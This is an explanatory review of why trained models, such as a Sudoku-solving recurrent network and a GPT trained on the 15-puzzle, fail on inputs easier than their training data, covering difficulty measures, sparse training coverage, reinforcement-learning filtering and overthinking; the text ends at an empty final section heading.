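# When capable learned agents fail on inputs easier than their training distribution

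## What it means for an input to be easier than the training data

The hierarchical reasoning model, a neural network for puzzle-like reasoning tasks, solves 55% of the grids in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus. The same network sometimes fails on a grid with a single empty cell, as Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*

Researchers have found similar failures in video-game agents, Go programs and language models. These failures are surprising because people who can do a hard task can usually do easier versions of it. For example, someone who can finish a very hard Sudoku can also fill in the last cell of an ordinary one.

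A learned system gets its behaviour from examples or trial and error, not from rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm automatically adjusts the system's internal numbers. Each input is an instance of the system's task, such as a grid, a maze or a question, and the training distribution is the probability of each kind of instance appearing during training. When a task calls for single answers, the algorithm compares each answer with the correct one and adjusts the numbers to reduce the average error, or loss. When a task is a sequence of actions, as in a game, the algorithm instead adjusts them to increase the average reward, which is called reinforcement learning. This produces a policy, a rule that chooses the next action from what the agent observes.

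Generalization means success on instances that were not in the training data. The usual test uses new instances from the same distribution. For example, the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme are new to the network but as hard as the ones it trained on. An instance is out of distribution if training never or almost never produced it. Such an instance can be easier than the training data, although the term usually suggests harder or stranger inputs, such as a longer problem or a blurred photograph. A nearly finished Sudoku is out of distribution for a network trained only on extreme puzzles.

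### Easier by what measure

The difficulty d(x) of an instance x can be defined by the work needed to solve it, such as the number of moves in the shortest solution or the number of positions a search program examines before it finds a solution. It can also be defined by counting features that make the instance harder, such as empty cells, obstacles or constraints. A third option is to use human performance, measured by the share of people who solve the instance or the time they need.

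These measures often disagree. *What Determines Difficulty of Transport Puzzles?* (Jarušek and Pelánek, 2011) uses data collected from more than 400 hours of human play on three puzzles: Rush Hour (slide cars around a crowded grid until one can leave), Sokoban (push boxes onto marked squares) and the Replacement puzzle (turn one string of symbols into another by fixed rules). *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles* (Pelánek, 2014) compares ratings of more than 1,700 Sudokus with the times people took to solve them. A correlation of 1 means the measure tracks human solving time perfectly, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

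| Puzzle | Measure of difficulty | Correlation with human solving time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rush Hour | Length of shortest solution | 0.90 | Jarušek and Pelánek |
| Sokoban | Length of shortest solution | 0.41 | Jarušek and Pelánek |
| Replacement puzzle | Length of shortest solution | 0.21 | Jarušek and Pelánek |
| Sudoku | Number of cells filled in at the start | 0.25–0.27 | Pelánek |
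| Sudoku | Steps of a backtracking search | 0.16–0.25 | Pelánek |
| Sudoku | Four ratings based on human techniques, combined | 0.84–0.95 | Pelánek |

The Sudoku rows give ranges because the data came from two websites. They also use a different correlation coefficient from the other rows, so only the large differences in the table mean much.

Jarušek and Pelánek illustrate the weakness of solution length as a measure of difficulty with two artificial puzzles, drawn as maps of every position and the moves between them. Both maps have the same number of positions and moves, and the same distance from start to goal, but on one every route reaches the goal, while on the other each wrong move makes the route much longer. Search effort can be a poor guide to human difficulty when a program doesn't solve puzzles the way people do. A backtracking program, for example, solves Sudokus by filling in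 cells by trial and undoing its guesses when it meets a contradiction, and its step count predicts human solving times worse than the number of filled cells does. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026), which rates puzzles by the number of positions a solver program examines, accordingly calls its measure an analogue of the ones that predict human difficulty.

Counting constraints is an unreliable way to measure difficulty because an input with fewer constraints is not always easier. Pelánek cites the problem of colouring the points of a random network with a fixed number of colours so that no two linked points share a colour. A colouring is easy to find when there are few links, and it is easy to prove that none exists when there are many. The hard cases lie in between, so removing links from a dense network can make the problem harder. Removing an inner wall from a Sokoban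 puzzle can have a milder effect of this kind. The old solution still works, so the shortest solution cannot get longer, but the puzzle now has more possible positions and search effort may rise.

Human difficulty only loosely predicts difficulty for models. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the published results of thousands of language models to estimate how hard each question in six test collections was for models. Human-based measures of difficulty, such as school grade or number of reasoning steps, mostly matched these estimates poorly. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems, and in some other collections longer answers went with easier questions. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* reports correlations of 0.32 and 0.33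 between students' and models' errors, on more than 3,200 questions from each of two exams.

Most of the disagreement disappears when the easier instance is derived from the harder one. Revealing extra cells in a Sudoku that has exactly one solution leaves that solution unchanged, keeps every earlier deduction valid, and reduces the number of cells left to fill. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, build their benchmark from question pairs in which the steps or knowledge required by the easy question are a proper subset of those required by the hard one. One easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. Its harder partner adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. Such a simplified variant is easier on almost any reading of d, at least for a solver that works by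 such steps.

### The expectation, and why training does not enforce it

The natural expectation is that the chance of success does not fall when the difficulty does:

if d(x) < d(y), then P(success on x) ≥ P(success on y).

Statistical models of testing often assume that every solver is more likely to answer an easier question correctly. In the Rasch model, which Kordi and colleagues use, a solver of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))). This probability is one half when ability equals difficulty. Lowering β raises it for every solver, so the model cannot represent a solver that does worse on easier questions.

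The expectation that tasks easier for people are also easier for AI systems holds fairly well on average. METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI progress by how long people need for the software tasks that a system completes with 50% success. This measure assumes that success always falls as human time rises. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people 3 minutes is hardly easier for the systems than one that takes 30. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analyzed 3,840 attempts at 50 computational mathematics problems and found that models generally failed more often on problems that had taken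 the fastest human solvers longer.

There seem to be many exceptions to these averages. If human time alone determined the chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs in Nguyen and Fithian's data should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A system tends to solve a given task every time or never, for reasons that human time does not capture. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found a related pattern in models up to GPT-4. Correct answers became rarer as tasks got harder for humans, but almost no level of difficulty was low enough to eliminate errors.

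Yang and colleagues measure such lapses with a consistency score, the probability that a model answers the easy question of a pair correctly given that it has answered the hard one correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the models they tested in 2024, scored 92.2%. They suggest, without measuring it, that people would score 100% if carelessness is ignored. A score below 100% does not by itself violate the inequality. The formula treats the two answers as independent draws, so a model that gets the easy question right nine times in ten and the hard one eight times in ten scores 90%, even though it does better on the easy question. The inequality fails only when the model succeeds less often on the easy question than on the hard one, which is much stranger than an occasional slip.

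Ordinary training does nothing to prevent it. The algorithm lowers an average,

average loss = Σ p(x) · loss(x),

where p(x) is the probability of instance x under the training distribution. In reinforcement learning the average is of rewards, over the situations that the agent gets into during training, and the same reasoning applies. An instance with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, whatever the system does with it. Suppose that nearly finished Sudokus made up one training puzzle in 100,000: a network that failed on every one of them would give up a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy. Nor does the sum contain any term that compares one instance with another. Two networks that agree on all the extreme puzzles and disagree on all the easy ones have the same loss if training contains only extreme puzzles.

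The inequality may still hold if what the system does on hard instances includes what the easy ones need. That depends on the system. Kordi and colleagues sorted questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained language models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The benefit was greatest at neighbouring levels and shrank with distance, sometimes until the model did worse than before the extra training. Yang and colleagues, however, found that training on hard questions made models more consistent than training on easy ones did. Both groups started with models already trained on vast amounts of ordinary text, including easy questions, so neither result shows what happens to a system that has never been trained on easy cases.

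A low loss also doesn't show how the system arrives at its answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) traces many failures of neural networks to shortcuts, which are decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but do not carry over to more challenging conditions. A shortcut relies on a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what makes the action right. In Pong, for instance, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can place its own paddle by the opponent's position. Geirhos and colleagues had harder conditions in mind, but making a task easier can also remove the cue. An opponent that stands still makes Pong no harder for a player who watches the ball, but it removes the cue for an agent that relies on the opponent's position.

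*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on simplified games so that added difficulty can't explain a drop in score, as it might on a harder variant.

### What a convincing demonstration needs

A low score on an input that looks easier could still have other explanations, and an experiment has to rule them out before the score means much. To do that, it needs at least four things.

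1. Proof that the variant has a solution. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, point out that another group's puzzle study drew criticism for including unsolvable problems. For a Sudoku with extra cells revealed, the original solution is the proof.
2. Evidence that people do no worse on it. Blüml and colleagues make this their definition of a simplification, and they ran a study with 128 players to check it.
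3. A check that the wording or graphics are no harder to read. Zhou and colleagues describe models that fail when the user types "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed with "3913 + 92 =". A failure of that kind concerns phrasing, not arithmetic.
4. A test that the system has the component skills. Malek and colleagues made trivial versions of well-known puzzles and then moved some of these to a new setting with the same logic. Every model they tested did better in the new setting, so inability to follow the logic cannot be the whole explanation for the failures.

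Human evidence can show that the variant is no harder as a task, but not that it is close to the training data. A game with its enemies removed can be trivial to play and still show the agent images it has never received. The check on graphics therefore matters even when people play the variant easily. It is probably the hardest of the four to carry out properly, because removing an obstacle nearly always changes the image too.

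### Failures of other kinds

Failure on harder or longer instances is far more common and is expected. If each step of a solution succeeds 99% of the time, a solution of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. Malek and colleagues distinguish tedious tasks from difficult ones on this basis. Counting the words in a longer paragraph requires no new idea, but it does require more steps without a mistake. People call such tasks easy because each step is easy, but the long version is still harder than the short one in the sense that it takes more work.

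Image classifiers can also change their answer when someone alters a picture by amounts too small for people to see. These alterations don't change the difficulty, so the altered picture is not an easier input. The distinction is not always clear. One of the variants that Blüml and colleagues built moves the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one or three pixels, which players often fail to notice and which hardly changes the game's difficulty.

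People also find some tasks easy that the system never learned in any form. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as tasks that people did quickly and AI systems could not do. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, only 11.1% of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour were easy for the agents, and 44.4% were hard. The paper attributes this to the demands of seeing and clicking. Such results reveal much about what the agents lack, but the failures are not paradoxical, because the results don't show the agents succeeding on a harder version of the same task.

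## Training data that almost never contain easy cases

The 15-puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small neural network that solves 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards but fails on a board that needs one move. Nobody can say exactly how often easy cases occurred in the training of most systems, but a short calculation gives the frequency for this one.

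### The 15-puzzle experiment

Bhatia used a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, which learns to predict the next token in a sequence. In an ordinary language model, a token is a word or part of a word. Bhatia's used only 17 tokens: the 15 tile numbers, a blank for the empty square and a full stop.

Each puzzle and its solution form one sentence. The first 16 tokens give the contents of the squares. Each move is then one token, the number of the tile that slides into the empty square, and a full stop ends the sentence. A sentence with an 88-move solution therefore has 16 + 88 + 1 = 105 tokens. The sentence never shows the board again after the start, so the model has to work out the current position from the starting board and the moves so far.

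Bhatia drew a million random starting boards, had a conventional program (the "teacher") solve each one, and trained the network from scratch on the resulting sentences. To play, the network receives the 16 tokens of a board and repeatedly adds the token it rates most probable. Before training, most of its moves were physically impossible. After training, Bhatia tested it on 3,000 new boards, and it reproduced the teacher's moves exactly on 2,996. It solved two of the other four by a different route and failed on two. Memorization can't explain this result, because the million training boards are only about 0.00001% of all possible boards.

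Bhatia then tried a board one move from solved. The network made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. On a board that was already solved, the right output was an immediate full stop, but the network again made a few moves and lost. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

This is unusually clean evidence of a failure on easy inputs. The easy board has a solution, and it contains the same 16 tokens as every other board in a different order, so unfamiliar wording or graphics can't explain the failure. The network also had the skill it needed. Only two boards are one move from solved, and every solution passes through one of them just before the end. The network finished correctly from one of these boards in nearly all of its 3,000 tests.

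### How rare the easy boards are

The 15 tiles and the empty square can stand in 16! different orders. Sliding can reach half of these, which leaves 16!/2 = 10,461,394,944,000 boards. Let N(k) be the number of boards whose shortest solution takes k moves. If every board is equally likely, the chance of drawing one at distance k is

P(k) = N(k) / (16!/2),

and a million random boards contain 1,000,000 × P(k) of them on average. For k = 1 the count is easy. The empty square of a solved board is in a corner and has two neighbours, so N(1) = 2. For boards at most 20 moves from solved, Bhatia gives a chance of about one in three million, using a count of all boards that Korf and Schultze published in 2005.

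| Boards | Number | Chance per random draw | Average number in a million draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Already solved | 1 | 1 in 10.5 trillion | 0.0000001 |
| One move from solved | 2 | 1 in 5.2 trillion | 0.0000002 |
| At most 20 moves from solved | about 3.5 million | 1 in 3 million | 0.33 |

There is about a 72% chance (e^(−1/3)) that the training data contained no starting board within 20 moves of the solution. Bhatia would have needed about five trillion solutions to expect even one starting board that was one move away. The 3,000 test boards had only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including a board within 20 moves, so the network could score 99.9% without the problem showing up.

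Bhatia's sampling gave every board an equal chance, but it was extremely uneven across levels of difficulty because some levels contain far more boards than others. Between one and 20 moves from the solution, the number of boards roughly doubles with each extra move. Most boards in this puzzle are 30 or more moves from the solution, so most draws are too. Sampling difficulty evenly would require drawing a distance first and then a board at that distance. If distances from 1 to 50 were equally likely, a million draws would include about 20,000 at one move, or about 10,000 copies of each of the two boards at that distance.

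The same problem arises wherever hard instances vastly outnumber easy ones. A random list of ten different numbers has a 1 in 3,628,800 (10!) chance of already being in order, so a network that learns sorting from such lists will hardly ever be trained on a sorted one. Some tasks, such as adding two numbers from 0 to 99, don't have this problem, since about 30% of those sums need no carrying.

Rarity alone doesn't fully explain the failure. Boards that need close to the maximum number of moves are also very rare, yet Bhatia reports that the network can solve the hardest puzzles, probably because a very hard board still looks like an ordinary scrambled one. On a random board, each tile has a one in 16 chance of being in its right place, so on average fewer than one of the 15 tiles is. A board one move from solved has 14 tiles in place, and almost nothing in the training data looks like that.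 Performance seems to depend on coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible instances the training data contain in useful numbers. A rare difficulty level can still be adequately covered if its instances resemble common ones.

### Why the ends of the solutions did not help

Every training sentence passes through easy positions on its way to the full stop. The network therefore had a million examples of the last move, all of them from the same two boards, and it is odd that these didn't teach it what to do when one of those boards came first. Bhatia's explanation is that the network imitates its data and the data consist of solutions to random puzzles. Why the late positions didn't make up for this is a matter of inference, but the way such networks learn suggests an answer. Training reduces

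loss = −Σ log P(token t | all earlier tokens),

so the network learns what comes next after a given text. For a person, a board one move from solved is the same problem at the start of a game as after 87 moves. For the network these are two very different texts. One describes a scrambled board and then lists 87 moves, and the nearly solved position appears nowhere in writing. The other spells out the nearly solved board in its first 16 tokens and stops there. The training data contained a million texts of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second.

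A network can do well in such training with any rule that works after a scrambled start. It might, for example, choose its last moves partly by which tiles have moved recently, a cue that is missing at the start of a game. It might also have learned that the token after the board is always a move and never a full stop. That rule holds for all but one of the ten trillion boards, doesn't hurt performance in training, and would produce exactly the error that Bhatia saw on the solved board. This explanation also fits the high probabilities, since nothing in training would have lowered the network's confidence on kinds of boards that were missing from its training data.

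Bhatia's results can't show which rule the network follows. One test would be to retrain it on sentences that describe the whole board after every move. If it then handled easy starting boards, the lack of written examples would be the likely cause. Adding simplified puzzles to the training data would be a more direct fix, but it would reveal less about the cause.

### Transfer between difficulty levels in language models

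Bhatia's network had learned only from its million solutions, whereas a commercial language model has already learned from many easy questions by the time developers train it further on a smaller set of examples. Studies of difficulty in language models mostly concern this later training, and test whether examples at one level of difficulty improve answers at another.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, went from easy to hard, the opposite direction from the 15-puzzle failure. Correct answers to hard questions are expensive to collect and often wrong, so they wanted to know whether easy questions would do instead. Their measure was

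supervision gap recovered = (E − U) / (H − U),

where all three letters stand for accuracy on hard test questions: E after training on easy questions, H after training on hard ones, and U with no training examples. A model that scores 50% untrained, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones recovers 80% of the gap.

The main tests used Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, on four sets of questions that included school science, college science and mathematical word problems. The model usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. Training used only eight or ten worked examples in the prompt, or 160 examples for the other methods. The benefit was smaller when the difference in difficulty was larger. On college questions, with examples in the prompt, the model recovered 74% of the gap when the examples were eighth-grade questions and 57% when they were third-grade questions.

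Hase and colleagues think the easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is. That seems right, since ten school questions can hardly teach a model college physics. It also means the result doesn't carry over to a system like Bhatia's, which had no earlier knowledge to bring out.

Kordi and colleagues tested whether training carries over from easy questions to hard ones and from hard questions to easy ones. Of the earlier studies they review, two favour easy training data, two favour hard data, and one found that training helps most at its own level of difficulty. In their own experiment, they trained seven models on one of ten difficulty levels at a time. The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the questions came from six sets of 756 to 12,032 questions each.

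The results varied a lot between question sets:

- On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest levels did worse on easy questions than they had before.
- On ARC, a set of school science questions, training at one level changed almost nothing at the others.
- On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the Qwen models improved moderately across levels, while the Llama models mostly didn't improve.
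- On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, training on the easiest level helped at neighbouring levels, but the benefit faded quickly towards the harder half.

The BIG-Bench Hard result is the closest of these to the 15-puzzle failure, but it is weaker than it sounds because a model can lose accuracy on easy questions and still do better on them than on hard ones. When Kordi and colleagues tested newer Qwen models without extra training, accuracy fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest, as is normal. The hardest level may also include questions with wrong answer keys, which end up there because nearly every model is marked wrong on them. Training on those wrong answers could reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

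Kordi and colleagues believe that earlier studies overestimated transfer because they used human ratings of difficulty and sorted questions into only two or three levels, so their hard questions included many that models find easy. This could explain part of the disagreement with Yang and colleagues, who found that hard training data made models more consistent on easy questions. Either way, Kordi and colleagues' advice to test models on both competition mathematics and simple questions seems sound, because a high score on the first does not guarantee a high score on the second.

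### Reinforcement learning that leaves out solved questions

In the 15-puzzle, easy cases were missing by accident. Developers of reasoning models often leave them out deliberately. They train these models by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, commonly with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer earns a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The size and direction of the adjustment depend on the answer's advantage,

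A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

If six of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73, so training makes the right answers more likely. If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

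If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that a group of eight answers is mixed, with some right and some wrong, is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is over 99% when p is 0.5 but only about 8% when p is 0.99, so time spent on easy questions is mostly wasted. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shorter but not Worse* that developers commonly filter these questions out, start with ones of medium difficulty and move on to harder ones. There is also some evidence for favouring hard questions in a 2025 study by Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, cited by Kordi and colleagues, in which GRPO training on only the hardest examples beat training on all of them.

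Bounhar and colleagues suspected that the filtering makes models long-winded, because hard problems need long solutions and models learn to associate length with reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model first on a mixture weighted towards moderately easy problems, leaving out only those it had solved in all 16 attempts, and then on harder ones. Its average output on six test sets fell from 11,491 tokens to 5,712. Average accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.6%, although the whole rise came from one set of olympiad problems.

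Training on the easy problems had no visible benefit on easy questions. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school word problems, accuracy stayed at 89% and the answers became about 6% longer. It is also uncertain whether the easy problems shortened the other answers, because Bounhar and colleagues compared the trained model with its starting point, not with a model trained the same way without easy problems. They also capped answers at about 16,000 tokens during training, which by itself encourages shorter answers.

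The model may also forget how to answer questions it no longer trains on. Training on one question changes the parameters the model uses for all the others, so accuracy on a solved question can drift down uncorrected once that question is left out. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, call a question mastered when all the sampled answers to it are right. During one training run they rechecked mastered questions 1,275 times, and 269 of the checks (21%) gave a mixture of right and wrong answers.

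That figure alone is weak evidence of forgetting. If a model has a steady 97% chance of answering a question correctly, it will get at least one of eight attempts wrong in 22% of checks, even if the model hasn't changed. A controlled comparison in the same paper is more convincing. Starting from one saved copy of a model, Qin and colleagues returned the same mastered questions to training either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the model fell behind on those questions. Using about 2% of training to review mastered questions raised average accuracy on eight sets of questions about images from 60.3% to 64.1%.

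It is doubtful whether any of this applies to very easy questions. The training set contained only questions that a smaller model had failed in all four attempts, so even the mastered questions were fairly hard. Reviewing them helped most, by 4.9 percentage points, on test questions that the model had originally solved less than half the time. Performance may be much more stable on questions that a model nearly always gets right before reinforcement learning. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the mastered questions and one without, and compare them on elementary questions.

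## Models that go on computing after reaching the answer

Bhatia's network kept sliding tiles on a 15-puzzle board that was already solved. The hierarchical reasoning model (HRM), the Sudoku network that can fail on a grid with one empty cell, often fills in an easy grid correctly and then changes the answer to a wrong one. Continuing to compute after reaching a correct answer is called overthinking, whether it only wastes computation or also makes the answer wrong.

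### How the hierarchical reasoning model works

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces HRM, a network designed for puzzles that need a long search. HRM has 27 million parameters, far fewer than most language models, and learned Sudoku from 1,000 puzzles and rearranged copies of them. It takes in the whole grid at once and repeats one calculation to improve its answer.

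1. **Input.** Each of the 81 cells contains a digit or a blank. The network converts each one into a list of numbers, and together these lists form the input embedding x.
2. **Latent state.** Another array of numbers, z, serves as working memory. It starts from the same values, z(0), for every puzzle.
3. **Repeated update.** A block of layers, F, combines the state with the input to give the next state: z(i+1) = F(z(i), x). Each application of F is a segment, and HRM runs up to 16 of them.
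4. **Readout.** An output layer turns the state into a probability for every digit in every cell. The most probable digits form the answer.
5. **Loss.** During training, the algorithm compares the answer after every segment with the solution and adjusts the parameters immediately.

HRM outputs a digit for all 81 cells, including those already filled in, and nothing in its design forces it to copy the given digits. It can therefore fail on a grid with one blank by changing a given digit.

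The "hierarchy" is inside F, where one part of the state updates more often than the other. The hierarchy seems to matter little for Sudoku. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) found that a similar network without it solved slightly more puzzles.

HRM also learns to estimate when to stop. However, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that it stops early only during training, where it averages fewer than two segments per Sudoku. In tests it runs all 16 segments, so if it solves a puzzle in the second, each of the remaining 14 must preserve the answer.

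### Fixed points and the one-step gradient

A state z* is a fixed point if another update leaves it unchanged:

z* = F(z*, x).

If you press the cosine key on a calculator repeatedly, with angles in radians, the display settles at about 0.739, which is a fixed point because it equals its own cosine. Ideally, HRM would settle in the same way on a state whose readout is the solution, and the remaining segments would not change the answer.

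Wang and colleagues also used fixed points to justify a cheap method of training. A parameter θ influences the final state through every earlier update, so an exact calculation of its effect has to store all the intermediate states and work back through them. HRM's training method, the one-step gradient, works back through only the last update of each part of the state and treats everything earlier as constant. The justification comes from differentiating both sides of the fixed-point equation:

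dz*/dθ = J · dz*/dθ + ∂F/∂θ, and so dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ.

Here J measures how strongly a small change in the state affects the next state, and I is the identity matrix. If J is small, (I − J)⁻¹ is close to I, which leaves ∂F/∂θ, the effect of the parameter within a single update.

This argument holds only if J is small. If the state were a single number, the exact effect would be 1.11 times the one-step estimate when J is 0.1, which is close enough, but ten times the estimate when J is 0.9. The state must also be at a fixed point, because otherwise there is no z* to differentiate and no reason to ignore the earlier updates. The method thus assumes that the network stays at a correct answer once it has found one. The loss after every segment penalizes leaving the answer, but only on puzzles in the training data.

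Jolicoeur-Martineau doubts that HRM reaches a fixed point in training, since it makes only four updates before the two that the gradient passes through. In the example that Wang and colleagues plotted, the state was still changing at that stage. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a smaller successor to HRM, scored 56.5% on Sudoku-Extreme with the one-step gradient and 87.4% when training backpropagated through a full round of updates. The one-step gradient therefore lowers accuracy on hard puzzles, but this comparison did not include nearly finished ones.

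### Failures on nearly finished Sudokus

Ren and Liu tested whether HRM keeps an answer once it has reached it. HRM solved 55.0% of the hard test puzzles, and later segments did not change those solutions. Ren and Liu then took completed Sudokus and blanked out one row or one cell. On these grids, HRM kept the right answer only about 75% of the time. In one example with a blank row, its answer was correct after the first two segments and wrong later. Somewhat less often, HRM never found the answer, even with a single blank cell.

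Ren and Liu don't report how many of these grids they tried or how many were complete failures, so the 75% is a rough figure. It is higher than 55.0%, so HRM probably still does better on nearly finished grids than on extreme ones. But it loses about a quarter of the answers it reaches on easy grids, while it almost always keeps those it reaches on hard ones.

Ren and Liu think this happens because the network trains only on very hard puzzles and finished solutions. The one-step gradient cuts the links between segments, so each segment in effect learns to turn an extremely hard puzzle into its solution in one go. A segment may sometimes leave a partly solved grid for the next one to finish, but they think this gives too little practice, and too late in training. They compare HRM with diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. Diffusion models train on every level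 of noise, whereas HRM's training is like using only the noisiest pictures and the clean ones.

The way HRM solves hard puzzles fits this explanation. On a single puzzle, its error typically stays well above zero for many segments and then drops to zero almost at once, whereas a solver that filled in a few cells at a time would pass through a nearly finished grid on the way to every solution. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, found similar jumps in TRM. In 99.3% of the puzzles that one version of TRM solved only after its usual 16 steps, one of the two parts of the state changed more at the solving step than at any step before. Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as refining its answer gradually, partly because its average error falls steadily. Ren and Liu also found a smooth average, but it hides sudden jumps that come at different times on different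 puzzles.

The training data lacked nearly finished grids, as in the 15-puzzle experiment, but calling it "very hard" is not quite right. Wang and colleagues drew their 1,000 puzzles from a pool of about 1.1 million easy and 3.1 million challenging ones, so some may have been easy for people. Even an easy Sudoku, though, usually starts with dozens of blanks. One of the easy collections in the pool consists of puzzles with 17 given digits, which leaves 64 cells to fill.

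### What the repair shows about the cause

Ren and Liu tested their explanation by adding to the training data one simplified copy of each puzzle, with a random portion of the blanks filled in. The failures on simple puzzles disappeared, and the network no longer drifted away from correct answers. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

The same paper reports a much higher figure, 96.9%, but that also depends on two kinds of voting. One is across versions of the puzzle with the digits relabelled, for example with every 3 and 7 swapped, and the other is across ten copies of the network saved at different points in training.

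| Method of answering | Original training data | With simplified copies added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single attempt | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Vote over saved copies of the network | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Vote over relabelled puzzles | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both kinds of voting | 85.4% | 96.9% |

The simplified copies add 4.9 percentage points with a single attempt and 11.5 points with both kinds of voting. The gain may be larger with voting because voting counts only the runs that the network itself stops, and a network that settles more reliably could make better stopping decisions.

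Adding easier grids to the training data was enough to prevent the failure. The network's design and the one-step gradient used to train it stayed the same, so neither makes the failure inevitable.

The missing grids may not be the only cause. A network trained only on hard puzzles, but without the one-step gradient, might also have kept its answers, and Ren and Liu did not test this. The simplified copies also doubled the number of different puzzles in training, so the rise to 59.9% could have come from the easier grids or just from more variety. To tell which, they would have needed a comparison with the same number of extra hard puzzles.

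It is also unclear whether HRM moved away from answers because it had not learned to stay at them or because the input was unfamiliar. F receives the puzzle as well as the state, and HRM did keep its answers on hard puzzles. This suggests that the unfamiliar input was the problem, since the original training data contained nothing like a grid with 72 or 80 given digits. If so, HRM kept computing past the answer because its training data did not cover such easy puzzles. A test could let HRM solve a hard puzzle, keep its final state, and then replace the input with a nearly finished version of the same puzzle. The solution is the same, so if HRM abandoned it, the change in input would be the cause.

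Mazes are a possible counterexample. Ren and Liu report that HRM's failures on 30-by-30 mazes come mainly from this kind of instability, although the test mazes were like the training ones. But a maze can have several good routes, and a test that accepts only one of them may count a change of route as an error. Krishna and colleagues examined 212 mazes that TRM had supposedly got wrong and found that 191 of its routes were valid, and that 75 of those were as short as the reference route.

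### Recurrent networks before and after HRM

Overthinking is an older problem in recurrent networks, which repeat the same calculation. In 2022, Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues described recurrent networks that got worse when they ran for more iterations than in training. Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026), in *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, credit two techniques with reducing the problem: giving the network the original puzzle again at every step, which Bansal and colleagues already did, and computing a loss at every stage, which came later. HRM does both and still lost its answers to easy puzzles, an unfamiliar kind of input. Unlike the earlier networks, it did so within the 16 segments that training allowed, although early stopping made such long runs uncommon.

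On hard Sudokus, extra computation now mostly helps. Krishna and colleagues ran two versions of TRM on 1,000 hard puzzles for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The share of puzzles solved at some point during the run rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for one version and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the other. The first version moved away from a correct solution on only 16 of the 875 puzzles it solved, and it had returned to the correct solution on all 16 by the end. The second version kept all 919 of its solutions. Both versions solved all 100 puzzles in an easier set, but those puzzles still had 46 to 58 blanks, compared with 55 to 60 in the hard set, so it remains unclear whether TRM can solve a Sudoku with one blank.

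Some newer designs deal with stopping directly. The network in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) halts when its state has almost stopped changing, and takes smaller steps if the state starts to oscillate. Inui and colleagues found a network that alternated between right and wrong answers to a maze as it kept computing. They average its predictions over many steps, so that the answer depends less on when the network stops.

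Neither method guarantees a correct answer, because a network can settle on a wrong one. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) describes a Sudoku network settling on a grid that obeyed every row, column and box rule but changed one of the given digits.

### Language models that continue past the answer

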